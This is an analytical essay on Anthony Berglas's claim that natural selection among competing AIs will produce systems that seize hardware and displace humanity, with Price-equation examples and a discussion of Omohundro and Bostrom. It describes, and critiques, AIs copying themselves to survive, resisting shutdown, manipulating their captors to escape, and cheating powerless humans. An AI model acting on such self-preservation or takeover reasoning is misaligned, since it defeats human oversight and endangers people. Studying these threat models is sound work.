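# Anthony Berglas's argument that natural selection will lead AI to displace humanity

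## Berglas's writings and the idea of natural selection

Biologists explain how living things adapt to their surroundings by natural selection, in which variants that survive and leave more copies make up a growing share of the population. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, has argued since 2008 that the same process will shape artificial intelligence. He expects intelligent programs to compete for computers to run on. In his view, the programs best at surviving and gaining hardware will displace the others, whatever their designers wanted, and will also displace humanity.

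In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace the general idea to the English novelist Samuel Butler. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, Butler predicted that machines would evolve until they held "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

### Berglas and his three texts

Berglas signs his essays "Dr", and several of them discuss how software affects the organisations that buy it. In *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail* (2008), he argued that automation had not made bureaucracies such as the Australian Tax Office more efficient since the 1950s, because growing complexity used up the time computers saved. An author index lists at least ten computer science papers from 1993 to 1999 under the name Anthony Berglas, several of them on recovering the design of existing information systems. The bibliography dblp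 lists a 1993 conference paper under the same name on automating the building of such systems. The name and subject match, but neither record confirms that this is the same man.

Berglas first made the argument about selection in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), which reached its ninth draft in January 2012. He says he developed its main ideas largely independently of Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the word "Singularity" for a runaway rise in machine intelligence, and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The paper concerns what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program at least as capable as people across most mental tasks. Because such a program could also write software, it could improve its own code and then use the improved version to make the next improvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.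 Berglas compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, slow at first and then very fast.

Berglas calls the human brain an existence proof that AGI is possible. He also estimates that about 0.01 megabytes of data separate human intelligence from that of apes, by multiplying rough figures for how much human DNA codes for genes, how much of that bears on intelligence and how much of it differs from a chimpanzee's. He concludes that a few clever insights might be enough to build a thinking machine. The estimate seems a weak guide to difficulty, since a short program can be very hard to find, and one of the inputs (that perhaps 10% of gene-coding DNA has to do with intelligence) is a guess. Berglas also thought that neural networks would probably be of limited use for higher reasoning, but large language models, which are neural networks, have since proved him wrong. His argument about selection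 requires only that somebody builds capable programs by some method, so it does not depend on the estimate or on his view of neural networks.

The paper's practical purpose is to argue that governments should ban the manufacture of faster computer chips. Berglas reasoned that hardware is easier to control than software, because a small team of programmers anywhere might write the decisive software, while making chips takes large investments, many specialists and extremely precise machinery. He cited the control of nuclear fuel as a precedent. Ideally, he would also have had existing processors destroyed, since he believed a machine as powerful as a 1990 desktop computer could still run nearly all the applications people find most useful. He expected the ban to provide only a temporary delay, of a few decades or perhaps centuries.

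In 2014 Berglas posted the argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members write a great deal about AI risk, under the title *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. The orthogonality thesis, which many of the forum's readers accepted, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Most of the post was extracts from the book he was finishing. One reader called it "full of unsupported statements"; another thought the main point quite valid if "goal" was read loosely, in the sense in which genes have reproduction as their function. Berglas replied to objections, and his replies, which LessWrong collects under the heading *All of aberglas's Comments + Replies*, are in places clearer than the post. One reader calculated from the displayed totals that six people had voted for the post and 19 against. These votes help explain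 why later writers on the subject seldom start from Berglas, though they are poor evidence about the argument itself.

Berglas self-published *When Computers Can Think: The Artificial Intelligence Singularity* as an e-book on 28 February 2015, according to Barnes & Noble's listing, and added a notice at the top of the 2008 paper saying that the book's website had superseded it. When he asked forum members to review a late draft, he described a book for a general audience that "does not simply assume that an AGI can be built" and that considers how selection would ultimately shape an AGI's motivations. The largest part of the book surveys AI techniques, from logic and Bayesian expert systems to vision, speech and robotics. Berglas also expects intelligent machines to arrive as a succession of increasingly capable software tools that people release and use in the real world. This matters for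 his argument because such products are already something like a population, in which some succeed and others fail, well before any of them is an AGI.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Talk of machines "evolving" is often loose. Butler and many later writers pictured evolution as a climb towards greater perfection, with machines as the next rung, and Boudry and Friederich reject that picture as outdated. The usual way to be stricter is to adopt the conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

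- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring, or copies, resemble what they came from.
- Differences in fitness: some variants survive and spread better than others.

Fitness here means how well a variant survives and spreads in a given environment. It has nothing to do with merit, and a variant that is fit in one environment may be unfit in another. Natural selection takes place whenever all three conditions hold, and only then.

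Bacteria in hospitals meet the conditions for natural selection. A few cells in an infection may carry a gene that lets them survive an antibiotic (variation). When one of these cells divides, both new cells carry the gene (inheritance). While the patient takes the drug, cells without the gene die and cells with it keep dividing (a difference in fitness). After enough divisions, the infection consists mostly of resistant cells, although no cell has changed during its life. In a patient who never takes the drug, the gene gives no advantage.

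Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require DNA, or even life. Darwin applied the idea to languages, and engineers have long used "genetic algorithms", which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best and vary them again. Berglas's favourite software example is the theorem prover, a program that finds mathematical proofs. Suppose two provers differ in speed, every installed copy is identical to its original, and people who need proofs install the faster one. Within a few years hardly any computer runs the slower prover, and in Berglas's terms it has died. The conditions hold even though people did all the choosing, because Lewontin did not restrict what can cause a difference in fitness, whether an antibiotic or a customer's choice.

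However, much software does not meet the conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich give the example of computer viruses. Some spread much more than others, but most make identical copies of themselves, so selection has no new variants to act on. Living things get much of their variation from errors in copying DNA. These occur about once in 100,000 letters, and cells then repair nearly all of them. Computers make very few errors when copying files, and random errors rarely improve a program, so useful variation in software has to come from another source. At present that source is mainly the people who write and train the programs, but in the future Berglas predicts, it would increasingly be the programs themselves.

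It is also harder to decide what to count as an individual with software than with bacteria. Berglas told a reader that an AI reproduces by getting computers to run it and by passing on its abilities to its successors, and conceded that this was "a little vaguer" than the biological notion. Two AIs that exchange parts until they are nearly identical might count as one or two, and one AI running on five computer systems might count as one or five. Berglas answers that an AI would consist of many replaceable parts that compete much as genes do, with a better theorem prover displacing a worse one inside a single system. Selection then has a population that can be counted, but this weakens his argument, because a theorem prover that spreads by being good at proofs has no ambitions, and his conclusion concerns whole systems that seize hardware.

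### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions establish whether selection occurs. An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 gives its size. When copies resemble their originals exactly, the equation takes this simple form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is each member's value for some trait, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one round of copying. A member's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves in the next round, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. In words, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance of the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness.

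In a hypothetical population of 100 copies of a program, 90 are the ordinary version and 10 are a version that places a backup of itself on another computer. The variable z is 1 for a copy with the backup feature and 0 for a copy without it, so its average z̄, the share of copies with the feature, is 0.1. In each round, an ordinary copy leaves one copy and a copy with the backup feature leaves two.

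- Average fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.
- The average of fitness times trait is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, since ordinary copies contribute nothing.
- The covariance is 0.2 − (1.1 × 0.1) = 0.09.
- The change in the average is 0.09 / 1.1, or about 0.082.

The share with the feature should therefore rise from 10% to about 18.2%. Counting the copies gives the same answer, since there are now 90 ordinary copies and 20 backup copies, or 20 of 110.

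If there are only 100 computers, the shares are the same, and the ordinary version drops from 90 machines to about 82. It works as well as it did before, and runs on fewer machines only because another version spread faster while the number of computers was limited. Berglas has this situation in mind when he says that there will never be enough hardware to run every program that could be written.

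The calculation does not depend on anyone's intentions. A programmer may have added the backup feature to protect customers against crashes, not to make the program spread, and the program itself need not represent any goal. The feature becomes common because it increases the number of copies. Berglas makes the same point about people. All of our ancestors had children who had children, and we have inherited the drives that brought this about, but those drives are for sex, comfort and the company of our families. Few people make decisions in order to spread their genes, and many use contraception.

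This result depends heavily on the assumption that copying is exact. Price's full equation has a second term for any systematic difference between copies and originals, and that term can outweigh the first. Suppose that in each round technicians remove the backup feature from half of the new copies that have it. Ten copies out of 110 then have the feature, or 9.1%, so it becomes rarer even though its carriers still leave twice as many copies as their rivals. A trait with a large fitness advantage may therefore fail to spread if something keeps altering it between generations.

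Chance can also affect which variants survive. A reader of Berglas's post objected that biologists recognise causes of evolutionary change besides selection, including genetic drift, in which a variant spreads or vanishes by luck. If a power cut hit the ten machines running the backup version in the first round, the feature would be lost despite its advantage. Berglas replied by describing how sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, but the reader pointed out that this is a different process. The objection has limited force because drift is strongest when populations and differences in fitness are small, and Berglas is mostly concerned with large differences. But it is a reason to treat the outcome of any one contest between a few AIs as uncertain.

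### Why selection needs many rounds

One round of copying moved the backup version from 10% to 18%. The next five rounds take it to 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and 88%, and it passes 90% in the seventh round. With an advantage of 1% instead of a twofold one, going from 10% to past 90% takes 442 rounds. How many years that takes depends entirely on how quickly the things make copies. A commenter on *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* observed that bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics in far less time than the drugs would need to change the human genome much.

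Software could evolve faster than bacteria. The same commenter suggested that an AI might send out many slightly different copies of itself, or test variants in simulation and release only the promising ones. Recursive self-improvement would provide variation through changes to the code, and inheritance through whatever the new version keeps from the old. It would not by itself provide competition, because a lone program that replaces itself with a better version each week produces a line of descent but no rival variants for selection to act on. Berglas accepts that selection would not apply to a single AGI without competition, but he doubts that such a state would last, because he expects some part of the system to start improving itself and come to dominate the rest.

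Another reader wrote that if we met an AI that had already travelled across the universe, we could assume that some kind of evolutionary pressure had acted on it. A newly built AI, such as the first AGI, would have no such history and "may do pretty much anything". Its behaviour would come from its design and training, including any selection its developers applied. Competition among AIs could change that behaviour only later, once there were several AIs that differed from one another and made copies of themselves.

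## Why Berglas expects selection to favour AIs that take over

Berglas expects competition among AIs to begin soon after anyone can build them, and he doubts that humanity would survive it. He never sets his reasoning out as a list, but his texts supply five premises:

1. There will be several AIs, or one AI whose parts compete with each other.
2. Hardware is scarce, so many programs that could run will not.
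3. AIs differ in how well they win hardware and keep it.
4. More hardware makes an AI more intelligent, and a more intelligent AI can win more hardware.
5. Nothing in an AI's situation favours caring for people, who use up resources and might threaten it.

Berglas concludes that the AIs best at competing for hardware will come to hold nearly all of it, and that people will then be displaced, as every other human-like species has been.

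The premises that there are several AIs, that hardware is scarce and that AIs differ in ability apply Lewontin's conditions to programs. Berglas doesn't state the inheritance condition, presumably because a copy of a program keeps the original's traits. Together, these conditions would lead to a population of AIs that are good at holding hardware. To conclude anything about people, Berglas also needs the premise that nothing favours caring for them.

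In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas describes AI applications as already competing for money, since they are expensive to build and there are always more projects than funds. Projects that attract money gain political momentum, which helps them attract more, and usefulness is only one of the reasons a project survives. For now, developers decide what the programs are like. Berglas thinks hardware will become the critical resource once a program can rewrite itself, because the more computers it runs on, the faster it can improve.

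### Whether the winners keep winning

Berglas's argument gets from gradual change to a takeover through the premise that more hardware makes an AI more intelligent, and more intelligence helps it gain hardware. Whether this feedback leads to a takeover depends on how an AI's gains grow with its size. Suppose one AI has 200 computers and an equally skilled rival has 100. If each gains 10% in a round, the larger AI stays exactly twice as big as its rival. If each gains the square of its holding divided by 1,000, they reach 240 and 110, so the larger AI is now more than twice as big. If each gains only the square root of its holding, they reach about 214 and 110, so the larger AI is now slightly less than twice as big. Berglas writes as if an early lead would always grow, but he offers no evidence about which pattern is correct.

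Beren (2026) expects diminishing returns in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk about worlds with many competing AIs. His main evidence is biological. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the others. One reason is that energy spent on one ability is not available for another, so organisms specialise. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, the species around it evolve ways to counter it, and its advantage shrinks.

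This evidence counts against the idea that one winner must take everything, but it only partly applies to software. A plankton cell can't take over a rival's body and run its own mind there, which is what Berglas expects AIs to do. Beren also gives a reason why AIs might grow larger than any human organisation has. Empires stopped growing partly because rulers couldn't trust their generals and tax collectors, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself instead. AIs could also displace people without a single winner, since a thousand specialised AIs might use as much land and electricity as one.

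### The world-domination tautology

Berglas writes several times that an intelligence good at world domination "would, by definition, be good at world domination". So if just one of many AIs both wanted to dominate the world and was capable of it, that AI would do so.

This is true only by definition, because Berglas needs "capable of dominating the world" to mean that an AI would succeed despite everything that people and other AIs did to stop it. Similarly, a burglar who can open any safe would open yours if he tried, but that is no reason to think such a burglar exists. The tautology implies that an AI of this kind would prevail if it arose, but not that one will arise.

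Berglas's second tautology is that the intelligences that have died will be dead, so the only ones alive in future will be those that survived. This too doesn't identify which traits help an AI survive. Berglas nearly conceded this in the discussion of his post, where he wrote as aberglas. He called it a tautology that the AIs with the goals best for existence will be the ones that exist, provided there are several AIs and their goals are not perfectly stable, but added that what those goals are is "unclear". He noted that killing people for their money is a poor way to raise grandchildren, because people who do it end up in jail, and that being friendly to other AIs might serve an AI well.

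Adding a claim about numbers turns the line about domination into an argument. Suppose, for illustration, that each new AI has a one in 1,000 chance of being both willing and able to take over, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of N AIs will take over is then 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 63% for 1,000 AIs and over 99% for 5,000. Berglas probably had this in mind when he wrote of a "large number" of AIs. But the chances are not independent, because each additional AI is also a possible opponent. The chance that any given AI could defeat all the others should therefore fall as their number grows. Beren similarly distinguishes being more powerful than anyone else from being more powerful than everyone else combined.

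Berglas gives two reasons to expect an AI that wants to dominate. The first is that controlling the world would help with almost any goal, which is the older argument about instrumental goals. The second is that people are competitive. Berglas expects them to use AIs to beat rival politicians, companies, research groups and nations, so the AIs would get competitive goals from the officials who run them. This second reason seems plausible, and it doesn't depend on natural selection among AIs. But wanting to beat a rival company is very different from wanting to rule the world, and Berglas doesn't explain how a program would get from one to the other.

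### Alice, Bob and Carol

Berglas thinks the real competition would be among components of AIs, such as theorem provers, rather than among whole AIs. An AGI could swap a component in minutes, so this competition would be much faster than the one among human genes, which compete over millennia because they can be combined only at conception.

He illustrates this in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* with three AGIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, each starting on its own computer system. When a fourth system becomes available, Alice expands onto it, and Bob and Carol share a fifth. Bob then writes a better logic component and gives it to the others. Alice and Carol do the same with components for learning and planning. The AGIs stop using the old components and become so alike that they are in effect one AGI running on five systems.

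Then Alice develops a component for game theory, the mathematics of strategy, and keeps it secret to dominate the other two. Bob and Carol respond by withholding their own inventions from Alice. Eventually Alice loses. Bob and Carol extract her game theory component, which now runs inside them, and then take over her hardware. Later one of the five systems becomes isolated for a while, develops independently and becomes a new AGI, Dave, who may partly merge with Bob and Carol.

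The story shows that AGIs are hard to count. It also shows that a component can succeed even if the AI containing it fails, since the component outlived Alice. Berglas compares the sharing of components to the way bacteria pass around plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can carry resistance to antibiotics. A bacterium spends energy releasing a plasmid and gets nothing back, but the genes on the plasmid spread.

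The story doesn't fit his conclusion well. The AGI that tries to dominate loses to two AGIs that cooperate. Hardware still ends up concentrated in fewer hands, as he predicts, but the winners succeed because they can form an alliance. Berglas also concludes that an AI will come to consist of the components "best at promoting themselves", but in his examples a component spreads because it does its job better and an AI or a person chooses it. His conclusion would follow only if components had some influence over their own copying, as plasmids do. An AI that tested each part before installing it could keep the useful ones and reject any that merely spread. Boudry and Friederich separately object that free exchange of parts may also weaken selection among whole AIs.

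### One AI without rivals

Several readers of the 2014 post argued that AIs would not have to compete, because the first to become very capable would protect its goals from change and destroy its rivals while they were still weak. One reader thought a head start of a few days would be enough. The outcome would resemble a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy.

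Berglas doubts that an AI could remain a single entity. Berglas argues that it would have to run on many computers in different places, with many processes working somewhat independently, and would almost certainly fragment to some extent. Even people have competing thoughts. Distance makes fragmentation more plausible because the parts of a worldwide AI would do a great deal of work between messages. A signal at the speed of light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, and in that time a processor running at three billion operations a second performs about 200 million.

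But working separately is different from competing. The cells of a human body also work separately, and most bodies hold together for decades because they suppress cells that multiply for themselves. Cancer occurs when this fails. Beren makes the same comparison for very large AIs made of many minds. He calls the danger "mind cancer" and thinks such an AI would be protected by its methods of keeping its parts aligned. How long one AI could remain undivided would depend on how good those methods were. Software has an advantage here because a program can compare two copies exactly and delete one that has changed, though this is harder if the copies are meant to learn.

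The reply also has a timing problem. If one AI gains control of the world before it has any rivals, what it does to people depends on the goals it has at that moment. Selection among its fragments would come later, so it could explain why a benevolent ruler eventually turned bad, but not why the takeover happened.

### How many rounds there would be

The objection that a new AI has been through no rounds of selection is also about timing. Software generations could be very short, and *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* describes AGIs improving themselves over hours. A variant with a 1% advantage becomes dominant in 442 rounds, which would take a little over fourteen months at one round a day, or about eighteen days at one an hour.

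These figures overstate the speed of selection if AIs are competing for hardware. A program can copy itself in seconds, but acquiring a data centre, by purchase or by force, may take months, and selection for that skill occurs only once some AIs have succeeded and others have failed. An AI could avoid this delay by testing variants of itself in simulation, but it would then choose its successors by whatever standard it already had. Boudry and Friederich consider it possible, perhaps even plausible, that self-improving AIs would plan their own evolution in this way, and they see no reason to expect blind selection for selfishness as a result.

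The objection is therefore strongest when the first very capable AIs appear, which is the period that matters most to people now living. A more recent essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), makes the selection argument more carefully, limiting its claim to agents that "arise, persist, self-improve, and compete in rich environments". A newly developed AI may have done only the first of these.

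### Why Berglas expects no altruism

Berglas thinks an AI that won every contest would be unlikely to choose to look after people, because he believes human kindness evolved by helping people survive and reproduce. People love their children because parents who did so had more grandchildren. They help their tribe because tribes whose members help each other do better, and because others shun those who don't help.

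An AGI would lack the relationships people have with children, mates and colleagues, according to *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. It wouldn't die of old age, so it would need no children to replace it. It could exchange components directly, so it would need no mate. People need colleagues because one brain can do only so much, but an AGI that wanted more done could run its own mind on its colleagues' hardware. Berglas adds that people are born with moral feelings they don't fully understand, which stop them robbing a pensioner even when they could get away with it. An AGI that had helped to write its own mind would know why it had each motive, and he expects it to keep the motives it judged best for its survival.

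Berglas concedes that distinct AGIs, if there were any, would benefit from cooperating at times, and that a reputation for honesty among them would probably matter as much as it does in human societies. A standard calculation from game theory shows why. Suppose each of two AIs gains 3 from an honest deal. An AI that cheats gains 5 once, but the other then stops trusting it, and it gains only 1 from every later deal. If p is the chance, after each deal, that there will be another, honesty yields 3/(1 − p) in total and cheating yields 5 + p/(1 − p). Honesty yields more whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.9, the totals are 30 for honesty and 14 for cheating.

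The calculation changes if the victim can neither retaliate nor walk away. Cheating then brings in 5 every time, and honesty never earns as much. The concession therefore offers people little comfort. Beren is much more hopeful than Berglas and thinks competition tends to produce cooperation, but lists roughly equal power among the conditions for cooperation. People would meet that condition while they controlled the electricity supply and the chip factories, but might not afterwards. Beren also accepts that AIs able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them might cooperate without having anything a moral philosopher would call values, which is close to what Berglas predicts.

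The premise that nothing favours care for people is therefore weak until people have become powerless, and fairly strong after that. It also assumes that selection has had time to remove any concern for people that designers put in. Indifference alone would not remove people, so Berglas must also claim that they would be in the way. He asks why an AI would "waste even 1% of the world's resources on man", and his evidence is that all other hominids are extinct. But those species lived much as our ancestors did and needed the same food and land. Gorillas, which live differently, survive in small numbers at our mercy. Boudry and Friederich recount that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has used gorillas as a picture of humanity's future. Berglas allows that a few people might be left in isolated parts of the world.

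### Switching off, Friendly AI and the chip ban

Berglas draws three practical conclusions, and they rely on different parts of the argument.

Berglas thinks people would fail to switch off a dangerous AI. Nobody can switch off a computer that belongs to another company or government, and criminals already run botnets, networks of hijacked computers that are hard to eliminate because they are so widespread. If the first developers locked their AI in a room, Berglas expects it would learn to manipulate them, or less disciplined teams would build others that escaped. This argument requires several AIs with different owners, including some that are good at keeping their hardware. It doesn't require any history of selection or any view about altruism, so most of the objections above don't affect it.

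Berglas also rejects Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's proposal to build a first AI that was reliably friendly to people and could use its head start to prevent unfriendly ones. Berglas calls this "probably just wishful thinking", because the AI would gain nothing from it and "the force of evolution is just too strong". But the proposal was designed to end the competition that evolution depends on. His objection therefore works only if the friendly AI splits into parts that compete with each other, and friendliness is a handicap in that competition. He argues only briefly that the AI would split. It is easier to believe that friendliness would be a handicap, since an AI that spends resources on people has fewer left for growth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously a related worry that, even if people solve the technical problem of giving AIs good values, those values might lose to "locust-like"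 ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, suggested a chain of AIs in which each controls a slightly more intelligent one. Berglas is equally doubtful about this, because he thinks a less intelligent machine is very unlikely to control a more intelligent one. His objection relies on the link between intelligence and power, and would apply even without selection.

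The proposed ban on faster chips follows from the premise that more hardware makes an AI more intelligent. It would slow every AI, friendly or not, and Berglas says it would leave researchers more time to work on Friendly AI. It would not weaken selection, because hardware would be at least as scarce as before. Berglas estimated that a machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop computer of the time would match the brain, based on a rough comparison between speech-recognition software and the share of the brain that handles speech. He admitted that supercomputers or botnets might already be powerful enough, which is a serious difficulty for the ban. Chips have become far faster since then, so a ban that began now would give researchers less time than he hoped.

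A ban would also have to cover every country able to make advanced chips. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three things that could in principle stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Governments that could enforce Berglas's ban would already have much of this coordination, and might be able to use it to limit competition among AIs directly.

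## Whether survival is a final goal or a means

Most writers who expect a capable AI to resist shutdown argue that it can't do what its designers built it to do once it stops running. It therefore has a reason to keep running even if it cares nothing for its own existence. This argument doesn't depend on natural selection. It treats survival as an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else, rather than a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. Berglas agrees that AIs will try to survive, but he thinks survival is the final goal and an AI's other goals are means to it.

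### Omohundro's drives

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro worked out the instrumental explanation in several papers. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because advanced AIs of any design would share certain "drives". By this he meant tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess:

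- Self-improvement: a better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself and to work around any barrier that stops it.
- Rationality: the robot would try to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, since these waste resources.
- Goal preservation: a future version that no longer cared about chess would play less of it, so the robot would protect its goal while changing the rest of itself.
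- Self-protection: the robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off.
- Resource acquisition: more space, time, energy and matter would help, and the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

A later text on Omohundro's website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that an AI might protect itself by making copies and spreading them out. Each copy would still usually want to preserve itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This matters for Berglas's argument because an AI that copied itself for instrumental reasons would create a population for natural selection to act on.

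Omohundro took the drive towards rationality from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Someone could charge it a dollar for each move and bring it back to where it started, three dollars poorer. An agent avoids this trap if its preferences fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

In his 2012 bibliography, Berglas complains that *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) uses economics to explain where goals come from, when "evolution drives economic behaviour". Omohundro's talk largely answers this objection. He said that markets and natural selection both push agents towards rationality, but only where competitors are already exploiting a weakness. An AI that examined its own code could also repair weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. Evolution may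 explain why people want money, but a chess robot doesn't need to have evolved to work out that it can't play after it is shut down.

### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made two claims on this subject. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that an AI's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent AI might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on one island or calculate digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

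The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Together with the orthogonality thesis, this implies that an AI could have a pointless goal and still be dangerous. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire computers without limit and to eliminate anyone who might interfere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the earlier arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, so they later put this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

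Bostrom considers keeping one's goals "even more fundamental than survival" for software. A program that can copy itself doesn't need to preserve any one copy if another will pursue the same goal. A reader of *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* described an AI that has turned all the matter it can reach into paperclips, except its own hardware. It should now turn itself into paperclips if it values survival only as a means, but stop if survival is its final goal.

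### Berglas's reversal

In his 2014 post, Berglas claims that there is "one and only one super goal for any agent", which is to exist in a competitive world. He compares a paperclip-making AI to an apple tree. People look after trees that bear juicy apples, so those trees' genes persist. Making clips likewise keeps the AI running, because its owners would turn it off if it stopped. Once people lost control of the AI, making clips would no longer help it exist, and Berglas expects selection to remove the behaviour. He writes that giving an AI an initial goal is like balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep the pencil up for some time, but it eventually falls and never stands up again by itself.

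Berglas himself used the instrumental argument in his 2012 paper. He called controlling the world "a subgoal of almost any other goal" and imagined an interview in which the computer HAL explains that it must stay alive to achieve anything else. In his 2014 post, he denied that existence is a subgoal of anything. But an AI could want to survive so that it can make paperclips and also descend from programs that were good at surviving, so he didn't need to give up the instrumental explanation to adopt the evolutionary one.

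Berglas's argument also doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it, because the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones last. Bostrom even expects aliens to have the motives typical of evolved creatures, such as avoiding injury and protecting offspring, but he thinks an AI might lack them because it need not have evolved. He and Berglas disagree instead about how much selection AIs will have been through by the time their goals matter to us.

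### Where the two explanations differ

The instrumental explanation applies to a single AI with no rivals or ancestors, whereas Berglas's requires a population. Bostrom is less confident about a world with other powerful AIs. He says they complicate an agent's instrumental reasons in ways nobody fully understands, and that an agent that starts late may find the resources already taken.

Berglas also disagrees with Omohundro and Bostrom about whether an AI's goals stay fixed. He expects an AI to lose any goal if doing so helps it survive. They expect an AI to resist changes to its final goals, with a few exceptions. It might delete a part of its goals that took a lot of storage and was unlikely to matter. It might adopt a real desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks. It might also come to value keeping promises for its own sake, so that others would make deals with it.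 Threats and deals matter most when an AI has rivals, so the two explanations are more similar on this point than they first appear.

An AI could try to survive for instrumental reasons as soon as it can foresee the consequences of a shutdown, whereas natural selection needs many rounds of copying to produce the same behavior.

Researchers could test instrumental convergence by giving capable agents many different goals. It would count against the idea if the agents passed up obvious chances to survive or gain resources, even when these would have served their goals. Berglas's claim is much harder to test, because he treats playing chess, cooking toast and loving one's children all as ways of continuing to exist. He conceded in the discussion that evolutionary thinking "can explain just about anything". A testable version would be that goals that use up resources and don't help survival become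 rarer in a population of competing AIs. Berglas's best-known thought experiment describes such a case.

### The contest between paperclip makers

Berglas imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers. One of them loses the goal of making paperclips through a random event or a programming error, and its only remaining goal is to exist. Because it no longer uses resources to make clips, it slowly outgrows the others and eventually displaces them.

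He gives no figures, so the ones here are purely illustrative. Suppose every AI can increase its resources by 10% a round, but the makers spend a tenth of that growth on clips and so grow by 9%. The deviant begins with one millionth of the makers' combined resources. Each round multiplies its size relative to theirs by 1.10/1.09, so the number of rounds until it matches them is:

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 1,513

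If the makers put half their growth into clips, they grow by 5% a round and the deviant catches up after about 297 rounds. A goal that uses up much of its holders' growth therefore disappears much faster than one that uses little.

The longer contest could not happen in this form, because 1,513 rounds of 9% growth would multiply the makers' resources by more than 10^56, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Growth would have to stop long before then. The AIs could still take hardware from each other, but the outcome would then depend on how well they fought or traded, not on how fast they could expand into unused resources.

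The deviant also fails to catch up if the makers postpone making clips until they have no rivals, because they then grow by 10% too and the deviant stays at one part in a million. Whether they would wait depends on how they value the future, as readers of *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* pointed out. With 10% growth, resources that could make 100 clips now could make 110 next round, so a maker should wait if it values a clip next round at more than about 91% of a clip now. One reader imagined a very patient maker that valued a clip today as much as two clips in 100 years, a discount of only about 0.7% a year. The reader expected it to beat an AI that wanted power but valued a 25% chance of ultimate power today as highly as a 50% chance tomorrow.

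This is a serious problem for the thought experiment, because a patient maker treats survival and growth as means to future clips and behaves just as the deviant does during the contest. The two are then equally fit, so selection can't favor either. The goal of making clips could still disappear through accumulated errors, since selection wouldn't protect it, but this might be extremely slow. If one maker in a million lost the goal each round and nothing restored it, half of them would still have it after about 693,000 rounds.

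The makers could also find and remove deviants. Removing about 0.9% of them each round would keep the deviants from growing faster than the makers (1.10 × 0.991 ≈ 1.09). If the makers used half their growth for clips, they would have to remove about 4.5%. These figures don't include any effect of policing on the makers' growth. If policing reduced that growth from 9% to 8%, the makers would have to remove about 1.8% of deviants each round to keep level.

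In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economist Balazs Szentes studies a similar question about markets. He calls an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if market forces contain the spread of "rogue machines" whenever the code of a few machines changes slightly. In both cases, whether a changed program spreads depends on what the programs and people around it do.

### Whether an AI could guard its goals

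The readers who expected the first very capable AI to destroy its rivals early also objected that it would preserve its own goal. A paperclip maker would guard against value drift, a change in its goals over time or between versions, because doing so would lead to more clips in the long run. One commenter credited two other forum members, cousin_it and Viliam_Bur, with pointing out that such an AI's goal would be hard to change by accident. The commenter suggested that the AI could keep synchronised copies of its source code on several drives.

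Such copying can be very effective against random errors. Suppose each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being damaged in each round. A majority vote among three copies fails only if at least two are damaged in the same round, which happens about three times in a million rounds. With five copies, at least three must be damaged, which happens about once in 100 million rounds.

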